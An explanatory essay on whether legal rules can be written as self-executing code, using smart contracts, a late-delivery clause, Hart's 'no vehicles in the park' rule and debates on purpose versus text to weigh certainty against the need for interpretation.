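# Can legal rules be hardcoded like smart contracts? Purpose, interpretation and the record of code that executes itself

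## What it would mean to hardcode a legal rule

Hardcoding a legal rule means writing it as a computer program that works out what the rule requires in each case and, in the most ambitious versions, carries out the result. The usual model is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Several governments are pursuing a milder approach, Rules as Code, under which they would publish official machine-executable versions of legislation. Supporters of hardcoding hope for law that is certain, cheap and the same for everyone. The main objection is that applying a rule well means reading it in light of its purpose, and that nobody can write all of that purpose into a program beforehand.

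### One clause applied in two ways

A late-delivery penalty is a good small example. Accord Project writes contracts for computers to process, and a clause in its documentation (*Example*) requires an equipment seller to pay the buyer 10.5% of the value of the late goods for every two weeks of delay, up to 55%, "except for Force Majeure cases". Force majeure is an outside event that excuses a failure to perform.

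Suppose equipment worth £100,000 arrives four weeks late. Two periods at 10.5% make £21,000. If the seller refuses to pay and the buyer sues, the judge has to do more than calculate the sum. Suppose the seller blames a storm that closed the port. A law firm's sample clause, Seward & Kissel's *Force Majeure*, excuses only an exceptional event, beyond the party's control, that the party "could not reasonably have foreseen", so the judge has to decide what weather a sensible seller would have expected in that season. The seller would probably lose if a supplier had caused the delay, since the commentary on international commercial law at Trans-Lex treats supplier problems as part of the ordinary risk of selling generic goods. The judge may also refuse to enforce the sum. Aline's *Liquidated damages clause* (2026), a vendor's guide to American contract terms, explains that courts uphold a fixed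 sum only if it reasonably measured the loss the parties could anticipate, and strike down one that works to compel performance.

In a smart contract version of the clause, the seller deposits the maximum penalty, £55,000 in digital currency, with the program at signing. When the goods arrive, a data service reports the date, the program computes the delay, and £21,000 moves to the buyer within minutes. In Accord Project's coded version, *Late Delivery and Penalty*, force majeure is a true-or-false value that comes from outside the program, so somebody still has to decide whether the storm counts and enter the answer. If the programmer leaves that input out, the seller pays the penalty even if the storm caused the delay.

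Even the arithmetic is ambiguous. The clause also counts a fraction of a week as a full week, so a delay of four weeks and one day counts as five weeks, or two and a half penalty periods. Under this wording, the seller could owe either 21%, for the two complete periods, or 26.25%, for all two and a half. A programmer has to choose one reading before the first delivery, while a court can wait until the parties disagree.

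### Why nobody can refuse to carry out the program

Lord Hamblen, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes a blockchain in his speech *Smart Contracts* (2024) as a record that many computers keep in identical copies, with no central master copy. The record grows in blocks, each a batch of transactions. Bitcoin, the best-known example, adds a block about every ten minutes. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (Raskin, 2017) contrasts a blockchain with paper files in city hall, where whoever controls the building controls the record. Each block also carries a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link, and the altered copy no longer matches the others.

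A smart contract is stored in that record. On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs, it has its own address and balance. According to Ethereum's guide for developers, *Introduction to smart contracts*, no user controls it, it runs as programmed, and interactions with it are irreversible. Every computer in the network runs the same code on the same inputs and checks the outcome. If an operator refuses to process a payment, only that operator's copy of the record stops matching the others. The seller in the example has no bank to call, because the money is already in the program's account.

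Participants in *Are smart contracts AI-complete*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much power a court would have over such a program. One argued that a judge who wanted to reverse a transfer would have to compel the people whose machines run the network, and that this had never happened. Another replied that the law can still force people to act and can confiscate money. Both claims can be true, because a court may be unable to stop the £21,000 from moving but still able to order the buyer to return it, provided it can find the buyer.

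Rickard (2022), in *Smart Contract Immutability*, lists ways to change what a smart contract does, although Ethereum's page for general readers, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, describes code that "cannot be changed once created". For instance, a contract can fetch its instructions from a second contract. Somebody has to build that in beforehand. Otherwise the only route is a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules or history that takes effect because enough users adopt the new version. A smart contract also has no direct access to facts outside the blockchain, such as what is on a loading dock. It depends on an oracle, a service that supplies outside information, and Hamblen observes that the parties then have to trust whoever runs the oracle.

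### Szabo's vending machine

Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, well before any blockchain existed. As Hamblen recounts, it meant a computer protocol that carries out what the parties have agreed. Szabo's favourite precursor was the vending machine. It dispenses the product to anyone who inserts coins for the displayed price, and its lock only has to make robbery cost more than the till contains. His general idea was to build contract terms into property so that breaking them becomes expensive.

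Szabo's second example was a car bought on credit. The design starts with a lock that only the owner can open. The lender needs a way in, so the designer adds a back door, then makes it open only after missed payments and close for good after the final payment. Each step brings the mechanism closer to the contract. Szabo joked that it would be "rude" to disable the car while it was doing 75 on the freeway. The buyer has missed the payment, so the condition holds, but no lender who understood the arrangement would want the engine to stop at that moment. Szabo saw that exception and could add it to the design, but also wrote that most contractual disputes involve an eventuality nobody foresaw or specified.

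None of this was a plan to replace contract law. In a later comment, quoted in the law professor Carla Reyes's *Emerging Technology's Language Wars*, Szabo explained that smart contracts do "by other means" some jobs that traditional contracts used to do, such as controlling assets. A smart contract may or may not be a legal contract. The Law Commission's *Smart contracts*, the web page for its 2021 advice to the British government, reserves the term "smart legal contract" for those that are legally binding, and concludes that the existing law of England and Wales can accommodate them.

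### Two meanings of "code is law"

"Code is law", the slogan most often attached to smart contracts, began as a warning. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) argued that software regulates behaviour as surely as statutes do, because it fixes what people can do online. The argument does not imply that an outcome is rightful because software produced it. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender, which makes speech hard to censor and crime hard to trace. A system for checking age could confirm that a visitor is an adult and reveal nothing else, or it could also disclose their name and address. Programmers choose between such designs, and Lessig concluded that citizens should examine those choices as closely as they examine legislation.

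The later meaning developed around blockchains. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted a hard fork to undo the draining of an investment fund called The DAO. A minority kept the old chain, and their declaration of independence, published by Ethereum Classic (2016), lists "code is law" among its principles and forbids reversing transactions for any reason. A longer manifesto, Ethereum Classic's *Code is Law*, makes the contract's code the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain, with no refunds for people who signed up to a badly written program. In *Notes from the Vault* (2016), Larry Wall, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, inferred that if the code really is the law, then whatever it allows is permitted, and draining the fund was legal.

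The manifesto does not go this far. It accepts that a supporter can consistently want stolen funds returned through the courts while opposing any reversal on the blockchain. Its claim is about what the network should do, and it leaves open what the law should do.

In *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes argue against the stronger claim. They rely on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom a rule is legally valid only if it comes from a source that the legal system recognises, so code does not become law just by working. They write, "Code governs the possible; only law determines the permissible." They accept that law can give code legal force. A legislature can attach legal consequences to a technical fact, as the 2022 amendments to the American Uniform Commercial Code do when they define "control" of a digital asset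 by what its holder is able to do with it. Private parties can likewise agree that a program's execution counts as performance. A legal system can therefore choose to hardcode a rule, within limits, and the useful question is when that is a good choice.

### Words, purposes, rules and standards

Every legal rule has a text, or letter, which is the wording somebody enacted or agreed, and a purpose, or spirit, which is the result that wording should bring about. The two usually agree, but they can conflict, as when a by-law bans dogs from food shops and a blind customer arrives with a guide dog. Purposive interpretation reads the text in light of its purpose, so a purposive judge might decide that the by-law exists to keep out unruly and dirty animals, and let the guide dog in. Textualism holds that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of the enacted words. A guide dog is a dog, so it would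 stay outside until the council amended the by-law. Textualists argue that the councillors voted on the words and may have agreed on little else, and that a judge who looks for their purpose can easily mistake a personal preference for it.

Textualism narrows the gap between interpreting law and executing code, but does not close it. Hamblen borrows the story of a shopper told to buy a newspaper and, if there are any eggs, to get a dozen. A person would bring home one newspaper and twelve eggs, but a program that follows the sentence mechanically would buy twelve newspapers. No textualist judge would read the instructions that way, because textualists look for the meaning ordinary readers would understand, and finding it takes work. Some American scholars want judges to search large collections of text for evidence of how people use a word, but critics reply, as Reyes reports, that a word's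 most common use need not be its plain meaning.

Legal rules also differ in how much they settle in advance. A limit of 65 mph is a rule in the strict sense because it fixes the answer before anyone drives. "A reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves the answer to somebody's judgment afterwards. The rule is easier to check, but it also catches the driver who does 70 on an empty road with a dying passenger. Contracts mix the two. In an example Hamblen takes from the legal scholar Harry Surden, an option that expires on 31 December 2020 becomes a single line of data. Many payments under financial derivatives are nearly as simple, since the sum due is an agreed amount multiplied by an interest rate and a fraction of the year. But if a party promises to use "reasonable endeavours", the programmer needs a list of the specific acts that would count. In the late-delivery clause, the 10.5% is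 a rule and force majeure is a standard. Even rules have open texture, meaning that it can be unclear whether a carefully defined word applies to a particular case.

### Encoding, automated application and final execution

People who argue about hardcoding often mean different things by it. The mildest sense is encoding, which means translating a legal rule from natural language into program code. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) presents a language called Stipula and uses it to write a magazine subscription contract. The buyer pays a deposit and then owes an annual fee. If the fee has not arrived when a one-month timer ends, the deposit goes to the publisher and the contract terminates. Stipula can run on a blockchain or a central server, so encoding a rule does not by itself determine who has final authority over how it is applied.

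Automated application goes further, because code applies the rule to actual cases, though a person or a court can still correct the result. A tax office that computes an assessment and hears appeals works this way. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, asks whether a decision still counts as human when the official who signs it does not understand the software's output or has no power to depart from it. The boundary between automated application and hardcoding also blurs when an appeal exists only on paper, since the code's output is then final in practice.

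Final execution means that nobody can appeal the code's output to anything outside the code. Ethereum Classic holds its chain to this standard. Legislatures normally enact law, officials apply it and courts interpret it, but Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law tends to fold all of this "into one stroke". The code must then cover every situation in advance. Where it doesn't, Hildebrandt argues, people need a way to contest the result through vague concepts such as good faith and unreasonableness, which the coding removed.

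The objection from purpose affects each of these differently, so the answer may differ too. An encoding can be useful even if it covers only the common cases and a lawyer handles the rest. Automated application will produce some wrong results, and its merits depend on how many there are, how much harm they do before someone corrects them, and whether the people affected can in practice complain. Final execution leaves no room for later correction, so the code must get every case right unless the people bound by it have accepted its errors in advance.

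Contracts already vary along this range. Hamblen distinguishes agreements written wholly in ordinary language, with code performing parts of them, from hybrids of words and code, and from agreements that exist only as code. In the first kind the words remain the agreement, so a court can judge the program against them, whereas in the last there is no text besides the code. The Law Commission, in the opening chapter reproduced in barnoldlaw's *UK Smart Contracts* (2022), places direct debits at the familiar end of the range and expects new legal questions mainly at the other end.

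### Why the idea attracts people

The first advantage of hardcoding a legal rule is certainty. *Introduction to smart contracts* observes that two judges may read the same contract differently and reach different outcomes, whereas a program gives the same result in the same circumstances. This is also an argument for equal treatment, since the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences or mood. But the argument holds only for circumstances that the program records. If the code has no input for storms, a seller whose delivery is four weeks late because of a storm pays the same penalty as one who is four weeks late because he forgot.

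Smart contracts can also save the cost of enforcement. In an example on the same page, Alice beats Bob in a bicycle race, and Bob refuses to pay the ten dollars they had bet, on the pretext that she cheated. A smart contract would have paid her at once, without a lawyer or a lawsuit, which ten dollars could never justify. The example assumes that Bob's accusation is false, but the program would pay Alice even if she had cheated.

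The strongest attraction of hardcoded rules may be political. Ethereum Classic wants agreements free of "corruptible institutions", and Raskin sees smart contracts as a way to protect individual autonomy from the state. For someone who lives under courts that take bribes, or officials who dislike people of the wrong religion, a mechanical rule could be much better than a discretionary one. But some discretion remains with the developers who translate the legal rule into software. Crafa points out that they build in their own interpretation before any case arises, and often out of sight of the people it will affect.

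Some supporters know all this and still prefer the code. In *Contracts, Code, and Complexity*, Ou describes holding tokens in The DAO when the attacker drained it, and wanting the attacker to keep the money. Ou valued "predictable risk allocation" and had accepted the risk of losing the investment, but not the risk that a panel of outsiders would reopen the bargain. This position is coherent, at least for investors who knowingly chose the risk. It is harder to extend to a statute, which binds people who never chose it.

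Wall doubts that unstoppable code will replace paper contracts, but offers what may be the best argument for hardcoding. When lenders replaced human credit officers with software, the software may sometimes have assessed borrowers less accurately, but the savings on each application could outweigh the losses from extra bad loans. On that view, a coded rule has to do better overall than the procedure it replaces, even if a good judge would do better in some cases. For most small disputes, that procedure is a form letter, a long wait or no hearing at all.

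## The argument that purpose cannot be fully written down in advance

The main objection to hardcoding legal rules goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. When a law's wording gives a bad result in a particular case, he argued, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

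In an example from the *Rhetoric*, a law punishes people for striking others with iron, and a man wearing an iron ring hits somebody with his hand. Under the wording he is guilty, though the lawmaker was thinking of weapons. Aristotle did not expect a longer definition to help, because a lifetime would be too short to list all the sizes and kinds of iron that should count. Yet the same book advises lawmakers, as a supporter of smart contracts might, to settle as much as they can and leave little to judges, who decide in a hurry and may favour their friends.

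### An inheritance, a park and a railway station

New York's highest court faced a harder case in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises the state's statute on wills as letting anyone named in a will inherit except in cases of fraud, duress or incapacity, with no exception for murder. The majority and the dissent agreed that the words, read literally, gave Elmer the property. Judge Earl, for the majority, asked whether the lawmakers would have said, if consulted, that they intended this, and the court denied Elmer the inheritance. Judge Gray, dissenting, thought that the legislature had already fixed the ways to undo a will and that a court could not add another. A smart contract written from the statute would have checked for a valid will and a death,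 then paid Elmer.

The most famous modern example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, noted that the rule plainly covers a car, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate at all. A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core of settled meaning. Logic cannot settle these cases, because the dispute is about whether the rule's term applies. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether a toy car is a vehicle, and if a program applies the rule, somebody has to decide by the time the program needs a value for "vehicle".

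Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words alone could settle even the core cases. Suppose local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to exclude it. Fuller thought an ordinary car seems an easy case only because any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or the safety of walkers, would exclude it. On this view, readers always rely on purpose but notice that they do only when a case is odd.

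Fuller's other example is a rule that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring in two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the man with the blanket, release the passenger and remain faithful to the law. A program connected to a perfect sleep detector would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

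Schauer finds Fuller's station example stronger than his truck memorial, because a truck bolted to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, whereas the passenger in the station was certainly asleep. Schauer also rejects Fuller's claim that words have no meaning until the reader knows their purpose. The memorial is a good counterexample only because a truck is a vehicle, since nobody would have thought of the park rule if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to mark out the core of a rule, but not that every legal system must. Experimenters have since used the park rule to test how far judges and ordinary readers rely on purpose. Fuller is still right that clear words sometimes produce a result nobody wanted, and that alone is a problem for rules written as code.

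### Ambiguity, vagueness, open texture and defeasibility

A rule can fail to settle a case in several ways, some of which programmers can fix quite easily. One of these is ambiguity, where the same words have two or more distinct readings. If a sign prohibits "cars or motorcycles with trailers", it is unclear whether a car without a trailer may enter. To encode the rule, a programmer has to decide whether "with trailers" also applies to cars. That decision removes the ambiguity, although it may be wrong.

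A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary, like "large" in a ban on large vehicles. Replacing it with a weight limit of 3.5 tonnes removes the vagueness. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The cutoff is arbitrary, but a computer can apply it. A standard such as "a reasonable speed" is entirely vague, so a programmer who gave it a number would be writing a new rule.

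Open texture is the possibility that an unforeseen case will unsettle even a precise word. Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the idea in 1945, used the example of gold. Chemists may have exact tests for it, but those tests would not settle whether a substance that passed them all and also emitted a new kind of radiation was gold. Waismann wrote that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can predict what will raise the doubt. A more practical example is the word "mother", which caused little difficulty until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up.

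Philosophers still dispute the details. Ben-Yami, a later critic, thinks Waismann failed to separate doubts about what a word means from doubts about what people know. Many philosophers also hold that scientific terms such as "gold" refer to something in nature whose boundary science can discover. That would not help much with "vehicle", "residence" or "delivery", whose boundaries depend on why people want the classification. However, Shapiro and Roberts point out that once a new case has arrived, speakers repair such gaps fairly easily by deciding the case one way or the other, or by coining a term such as "gestational mother". Open texture is therefore a much more serious problem for a program that nobody can amend.

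Defeasibility is a different problem because the rule's words are clear. A defeasible rule gives way to an exception that its text does not state. Schauer's examples include a surgeon, imagined by the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who performs an emergency operation in a town that prohibits drawing blood in the streets. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court refused to apply a statute against obstructing the mail to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. Neither case required a better definition of "blood" or "obstruct". The Riggs case and the sleeping passenger are also examples of defeasibility. More precise drafting can prevent a particular failure of this kind, but only after somebody has thought of it.

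### The park rule as a program

A programmer could write Hart's rule in two lines:

```
if vehicle: refuse entry
otherwise: allow entry
```

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) gives the example of an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, which a coded ban on vehicles in a park would turn away. An exception for ambulances would also let in a crew looking for a shady place to eat lunch, so the code must also check whether the ambulance is answering a call. A truck used as a memorial needs an exception as well. To stop anyone with a truck from calling it a memorial, the programmer requires a permit from the council.

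A drone raises the opposite difficulty. It may not be a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but a council that wanted a quiet park and safe paths would probably want most drones kept out. The programmer therefore adds a prohibition. But a drone may be carrying a defibrillator to the heart-attack victim, so the prohibition needs an exception of its own. Caputo warns that legal codes can expand in this way without end, as definitions and exceptions acquire their own definitions and exceptions. The program now reads:

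```
if drone: allow entry only if carrying medical supplies
else if not vehicle: allow entry
else if ambulance and answering a call: allow entry
else if memorial and has a council permit: allow entry
else: refuse entry
```

The program uses seven yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Each additional fact doubles that number. Thirteen more would not be hard to find (whether the driver is disabled, whether the park is closed, whether the engine is electric), and 20 facts have 1,048,576 combinations. A person who spent ten seconds on each combination would need about 73 forty-hour weeks to check that the program always gives a sensible answer.

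Nobody has to write a million rules. In the example, five lines cover all 128 combinations, and the last line catches whatever the others miss. Computers can also do much of the checking. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes using a solver, a program that looks for any input that would violate a stated requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every input. Suppose the programmer requires that an ambulance answering a call must always get in. The solver would find a violation in the five lines above. An unmanned air ambulance flying empty to collect a patient is a drone without medical supplies, so the drone line, which comes first, would keep it out. Moving the ambulance line to the top fixes the mistake.

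The solver can search only the facts on the list. Suppose a mother drives her own car across the park because her son has stopped breathing and the hospital is on the other side. Her car is a vehicle, and it is not a drone, an ambulance or a memorial. All seven of her entries match those of a man taking a short cut to play golf. Like the late-delivery program with no input for storms, this program cannot distinguish the two cases. If she should be let in and he should not, it must get one of them wrong. Better code cannot fix this while the list of facts stays the same.

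The programmer can add "medical emergency" to the list, but somebody may later drive through the park to escape a fire, which isn't on it. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) describes this as code's limited ontology, meaning that the program responds only to the conditions its designer thought to represent. The programmer could instead add a general entry for "other good reason", but then a person has to judge the reason and enter the answer, as with force majeure in the coded late-delivery clause.

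### Is it impossible?

Saying that purpose "cannot" be written down may mean that writing it down is impossible, that it costs too much, or that it gives programmers authority they should not have. People often shift between these claims, although the evidence for each is different.

In a passage of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Diver quotes, Hart argued that lawmakers cannot settle everything in advance. They could if the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew them all and every way they could combine, but "[p]lainly this world is not our world." Hart also suggested that every legal rule carries an implied "unless", followed by exceptions that nobody can list completely beforehand.

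Some legal rules operate in a world almost as small as the one Hart imagined. Heydari and Leowald work through the German rules for calculating deadlines. A period triggered by an event starts the next day. One month from 31 January ends on the last day of February, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. A program can calculate all of this from a date and a calendar, and nobody has to consider what the legislature wanted. But German civil procedure also allows a court to grant relief to a party who missed certain deadlines through no fault of their own. Somebody still has to decide whether, for example, a stroke on the last afternoon excuses the delay.

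Schauer replies to Hart, more radically, that a legal system does not have to honour the "unless". It can apply the words and accept the bad result in order to deny judges, officials and police officers the power to rewrite rules as they think best, since they may be wrong. American courts have sometimes done this. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" against people who had filed on 31 December, although Congress had very probably meant to include that day. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), it applied the Endangered Species Act to protect a three-inch fish, although the majority admitted that the cost to the public was great. Even after *Riggs*, other courts have let people inherit from someone for whose death they bore some responsibility. Most rules also take effect without reaching a judge, as when a family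 in a pickup truck sees the sign at the park gate and turns round.

This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, because a rule that is allowed to misfire does not need to contain its whole purpose. It can also be reasonable for each judge to apply the words even if this produces some injustice, just as a defence lawyer can reasonably argue for a client who may be guilty. But Schauer is defending rules inside a legal system whose legislature can change them. Congress amended the Endangered Species Act in the same year as the decision about the fish. Supporters of final execution would have to accept misfires without that remedy, unless somebody had built a way to change the code.

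A more technical reply uses defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that followed from the earlier premises. In ordinary logic, adding premises never does this. For example, the rule "Vehicles stay out" supports the conclusion that a particular vehicle must stay out, but in defeasible logic that conclusion no longer holds once we learn that the vehicle is an ambulance on a call. Lawyers already write statutes in this form, with a general rule in one section and exceptions in later ones.

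Catala, a programming language for legislation, builds the pattern into its basic expressions. As Heydari and Leowald describe it, each default has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception produces a value, the program returns that value. If none does, the program returns the ordinary result when the condition is true and reports that the rule supplies no answer when it is false. If two or more exceptions produce values, it reports a conflict. So if one exception admits ambulances on a call and another keeps everybody off a damaged bridge, an ambulance on a call at the bridge produces an error message instead of an arbitrary decision. This is an advantage over programs like the one in the park example, where the last line decides every remaining case.

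The mother driving her son to hospital would still get an ordinary refusal, with no conflict or gap reported. Defeasible logic makes it easy for programmers to add an exception, but only once they know about it. It also leaves other problems unresolved. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a puzzle about a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. An owner who gets a dog has broken one rule, and now appears to be both forbidden and obliged to put up a fence. Wiles's implementation stops at this point, although courts routinely decide disputes about what people owe after breaking a rule.

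### Does it cost too much?

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every contingency. Jean Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) discusses the usual explanations: the parties cannot foresee everything, writing terms costs money, and so does enforcing them. On the last two, people leave gaps on purpose. If a contingency has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a £100,000 dispute, a clause that prevents the dispute is worth £10, which is less than a lawyer would charge to draft it. The same calculation applies to a coded contract, with the added expense of testing the clause and finding an oracle that can report whether the contingency has occurred.

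The legal economist Louis Kaplow applied similar reasoning to legislation in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Because a rule fixes the answer in advance and a standard leaves it until afterwards, rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people trying to work out what they may do. If millions of people face nearly the same situation, it makes sense to study it once and publish the answer. If a situation is rare, or every instance is different, waiting is cheaper because a court has to decide only the cases that occur. Perhaps thirty of the million combinations at the park gate will ever occur, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

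Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can take account of as many circumstances as a standard if somebody pays for the work. The cost objection is therefore much narrower than the claim that purpose cannot be fully written down. Reasoning about cost can also favour hardcoding, because a computer applies a rule to each additional case for almost nothing, so a complicated rule becomes worthwhile with fewer cases than before.

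Tax software is the obvious success in writing legal rules as code. Wiles attributes this to inputs that are mostly numbers, reasoning that is mostly arithmetic, and facts that are already in digital form. Illegal results mostly come from people manipulating how real events are recorded in the accounts, and tax law has anti-avoidance rules for some such arrangements. Outside such areas, writing the code can be very laborious. Wiles fully formalises a one-line instruction that people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The formalisation needs separate variables for the blondness, the wearing, the not-wearing and the leaving, and Wiles remarks that "no lawyer will ever write it".

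Heydari and Leowald suggest, in effect, that programmers formalise the law after courts have interpreted it. Courts have to interpret rules anyway, and each decision leaves less for the next court to settle. The proposal uses a theory of precedent from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court keeps a moped out of the park because its motor and speed endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. The decision ranks danger above recreation. A motorised scooter raises the same two considerations, so the next court has to keep it out too. A child's tricycle raises only recreation, so it is allowed in. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has yet weighed, so the ranking doesn't cover it until a court rules.

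The same process has settled much larger questions. The American Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and whether a given activity is "economic" can be very uncertain. But since *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a lower court no longer has to work out for itself whether growing marijuana for personal medical use counts. Heydari and Leowald expect the uncertain area to keep shrinking as decisions accumulate, so that a program can check more cases.

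That is plausible for scooters, and for any field with many decided cases and few surprises, but less plausible for law in general. The uncertain area shrinks only if courts settle questions faster than new ones arise, and Hart thought "human invention and natural processes" would go on producing them. Courts also change their minds. One of Heydari and Leowald's examples concerns whether a dredge was a "vessel". A federal appeals court treated an earlier decision about a similar platform as settling that it was not, but the Supreme Court reversed in 2005, so a program that encoded the supposedly settled answer would have been wrong.

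Heydari and Leowald also accept that their checker cannot determine whether the code states the right rule. If the rule is wrong, the checker will verify a wrong conclusion. They propose to reduce this risk by using worked examples from legal commentaries and having lawyers review the code beside the statute. These precautions are sensible, but they make the method depend on continuing legal interpretation and on somebody being able to update the program when that interpretation changes.

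### Who gets to decide?

The remaining claim is that a rule may have no single agreed purpose, which would matter even if complete code were possible and easy to write. Suppose three councillors voted for the park rule because they wanted quiet, and four because they wanted safety. Admitting an electric scooter would keep the park quiet but could make it less safe. The council never had to choose between these purposes, but the programmer does, and that choice will bind everyone who comes to the gate.

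Such gaps are often deliberate. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, notes that legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous because a clear commitment would be politically awkward, and because stating their aims completely would expose matters on which they expect a fight. Even a perfect programmer therefore could not faithfully translate everything the legislature wanted into code, because on some points it had not decided what it wanted.

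Diver objects that software makers decide such things without the procedures that make legislation legitimate. In an example from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski, a library lends electronic books that delete themselves when the loan ends. The written rules are much the same as before, with a limit on loans and a return date. But a librarian might have given more time to a student who fell ill during exams. The new system's designer removed that possibility, perhaps without noticing there was a decision to make.

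Textualists would reply to part of this by saying that nobody, whether judge or programmer, should choose between the councillors' purposes. The council enacted the word "vehicle", they would say, and the programmer should implement its ordinary meaning. A legislature could go further and enact the program itself, which would make any choices in it legally the legislature's own. This would answer the formal complaint about unelected programmers, but it would do little practical good if the members could not read the program they were voting for.

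Supporters of hardcoding can point out that somebody always has this authority. If programmers do not settle the scooter's status, a judge or a park warden will, and Schauer's warning about officials who misjudge the best outcome applies to them as well. But a judge's authority is easier to control than a programmer's, because a judge decides one case after hearing what happened, normally gives reasons and may face an appeal, while a programmer decides thousands of cases before any of them has happened. Sileno proposes assuming that some of the programmer's decisions will be wrong, and building systems in which people can appeal and courts can overrule the result. This answers much of the objection to automated application, but not the objection to final execution, which allows neither appeal nor overruling by a court.

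### Would textualism make hardcoding possible?

If textualism is right, the objection from purpose is much weaker. A textualist who always follows clear words must accept a program that pays Elmer Palmer or fines the sleeping passenger, and Judge Gray would have let Elmer inherit for much the same reason. On this view, the program gives the answer a judge should give in such cases, and gives it sooner. The objection still applies to textualists who make an exception for absurd results, because somebody has to recognise that a result is absurd.

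But even strict textualists read a statute alongside the rest of the law. The mother who drives her son across the park may have a defence of necessity, which excuses a minor offence that prevents a much greater harm. That defence comes from elsewhere in the legal system, and a textualist can apply it without changing the wording of the park rule. A program that contained only the park rule would omit the defence. To add it, a programmer would have to encode a standard that depends on how serious the danger was and what else she could have done.

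Ordinary meaning also has a penumbra. Schauer quotes a dictionary that defines a vehicle as a means of conveyance used for transporting people or goods. On that definition, a delivery drone looks like a vehicle, but a drone that only takes photographs may not be one, unless its camera counts as goods. A textualist who never mentioned the council's aims would still have to make a judgment about language to settle the point.

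The Supreme Court had to make a judgment of this kind in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Schauer thinks almost certainly gave Hart the idea for the park. William McBoyle had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown across state lines, and a 1919 statute made it a crime to transport a stolen motor vehicle that way. The statute's definition included any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that wording, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court reversed it because "vehicle" in everyday speech suggested something that moves on land. A programmer encoding the definition in 1919 would have had to enter true or false for aeroplanes twelve years before the Supreme Court ruled.

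## Whether program code itself needs interpreting

In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2023), the law professor James Grimmelmann argues that a program can have at least three meanings. Much of the appeal of smart contracts depends on the assumption that code, unlike a statute, has one fixed meaning. On that assumption, once a programmer has entered true or false for aeroplanes, the argument about the word "vehicle" seems to be over, because anyone can run the program to see what it requires.

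### Three meanings of a withdrawal function

Suppose a bank uses this short function to let customers take out money:

```
withdraw(amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        pay amount to the customer
        balance = balance + amount
```

The last line should subtract. As it stands, a customer with £100 who withdraws £100 ends up with a recorded balance of £200, and can withdraw that too.

The naive functional meaning of a program is whatever happens when a particular computer runs it on a particular occasion. If a cosmic ray hits the memory chip just after the balance check and flips the binary digit worth 1,024 in the amount, the machine pays out £1,124 instead of £100. On the naive view, paying out £1,124 is what the program meant on that occasion.

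The literal functional meaning is what the program would do on a computer that works correctly. On this reading, the customer gets £100 and the balance rises to £200. This includes the effect of the plus sign but not that of the cosmic ray.

A program's ordinary functional meaning is what reasonable people in the programmer's position would expect it to do if it had no bugs. Any programmer who saw the function would agree that it should give the customer £100 and reduce the balance to zero.

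Programmers need all three ideas to debug a program, because they have to find out whether the machine departed from the code or the code departed from what its author wanted. On a blockchain the machine is rarely the cause, because the rest of the network outvotes a faulty computer. Disputes about smart contracts are therefore mostly between the literal and the ordinary meaning of the code.

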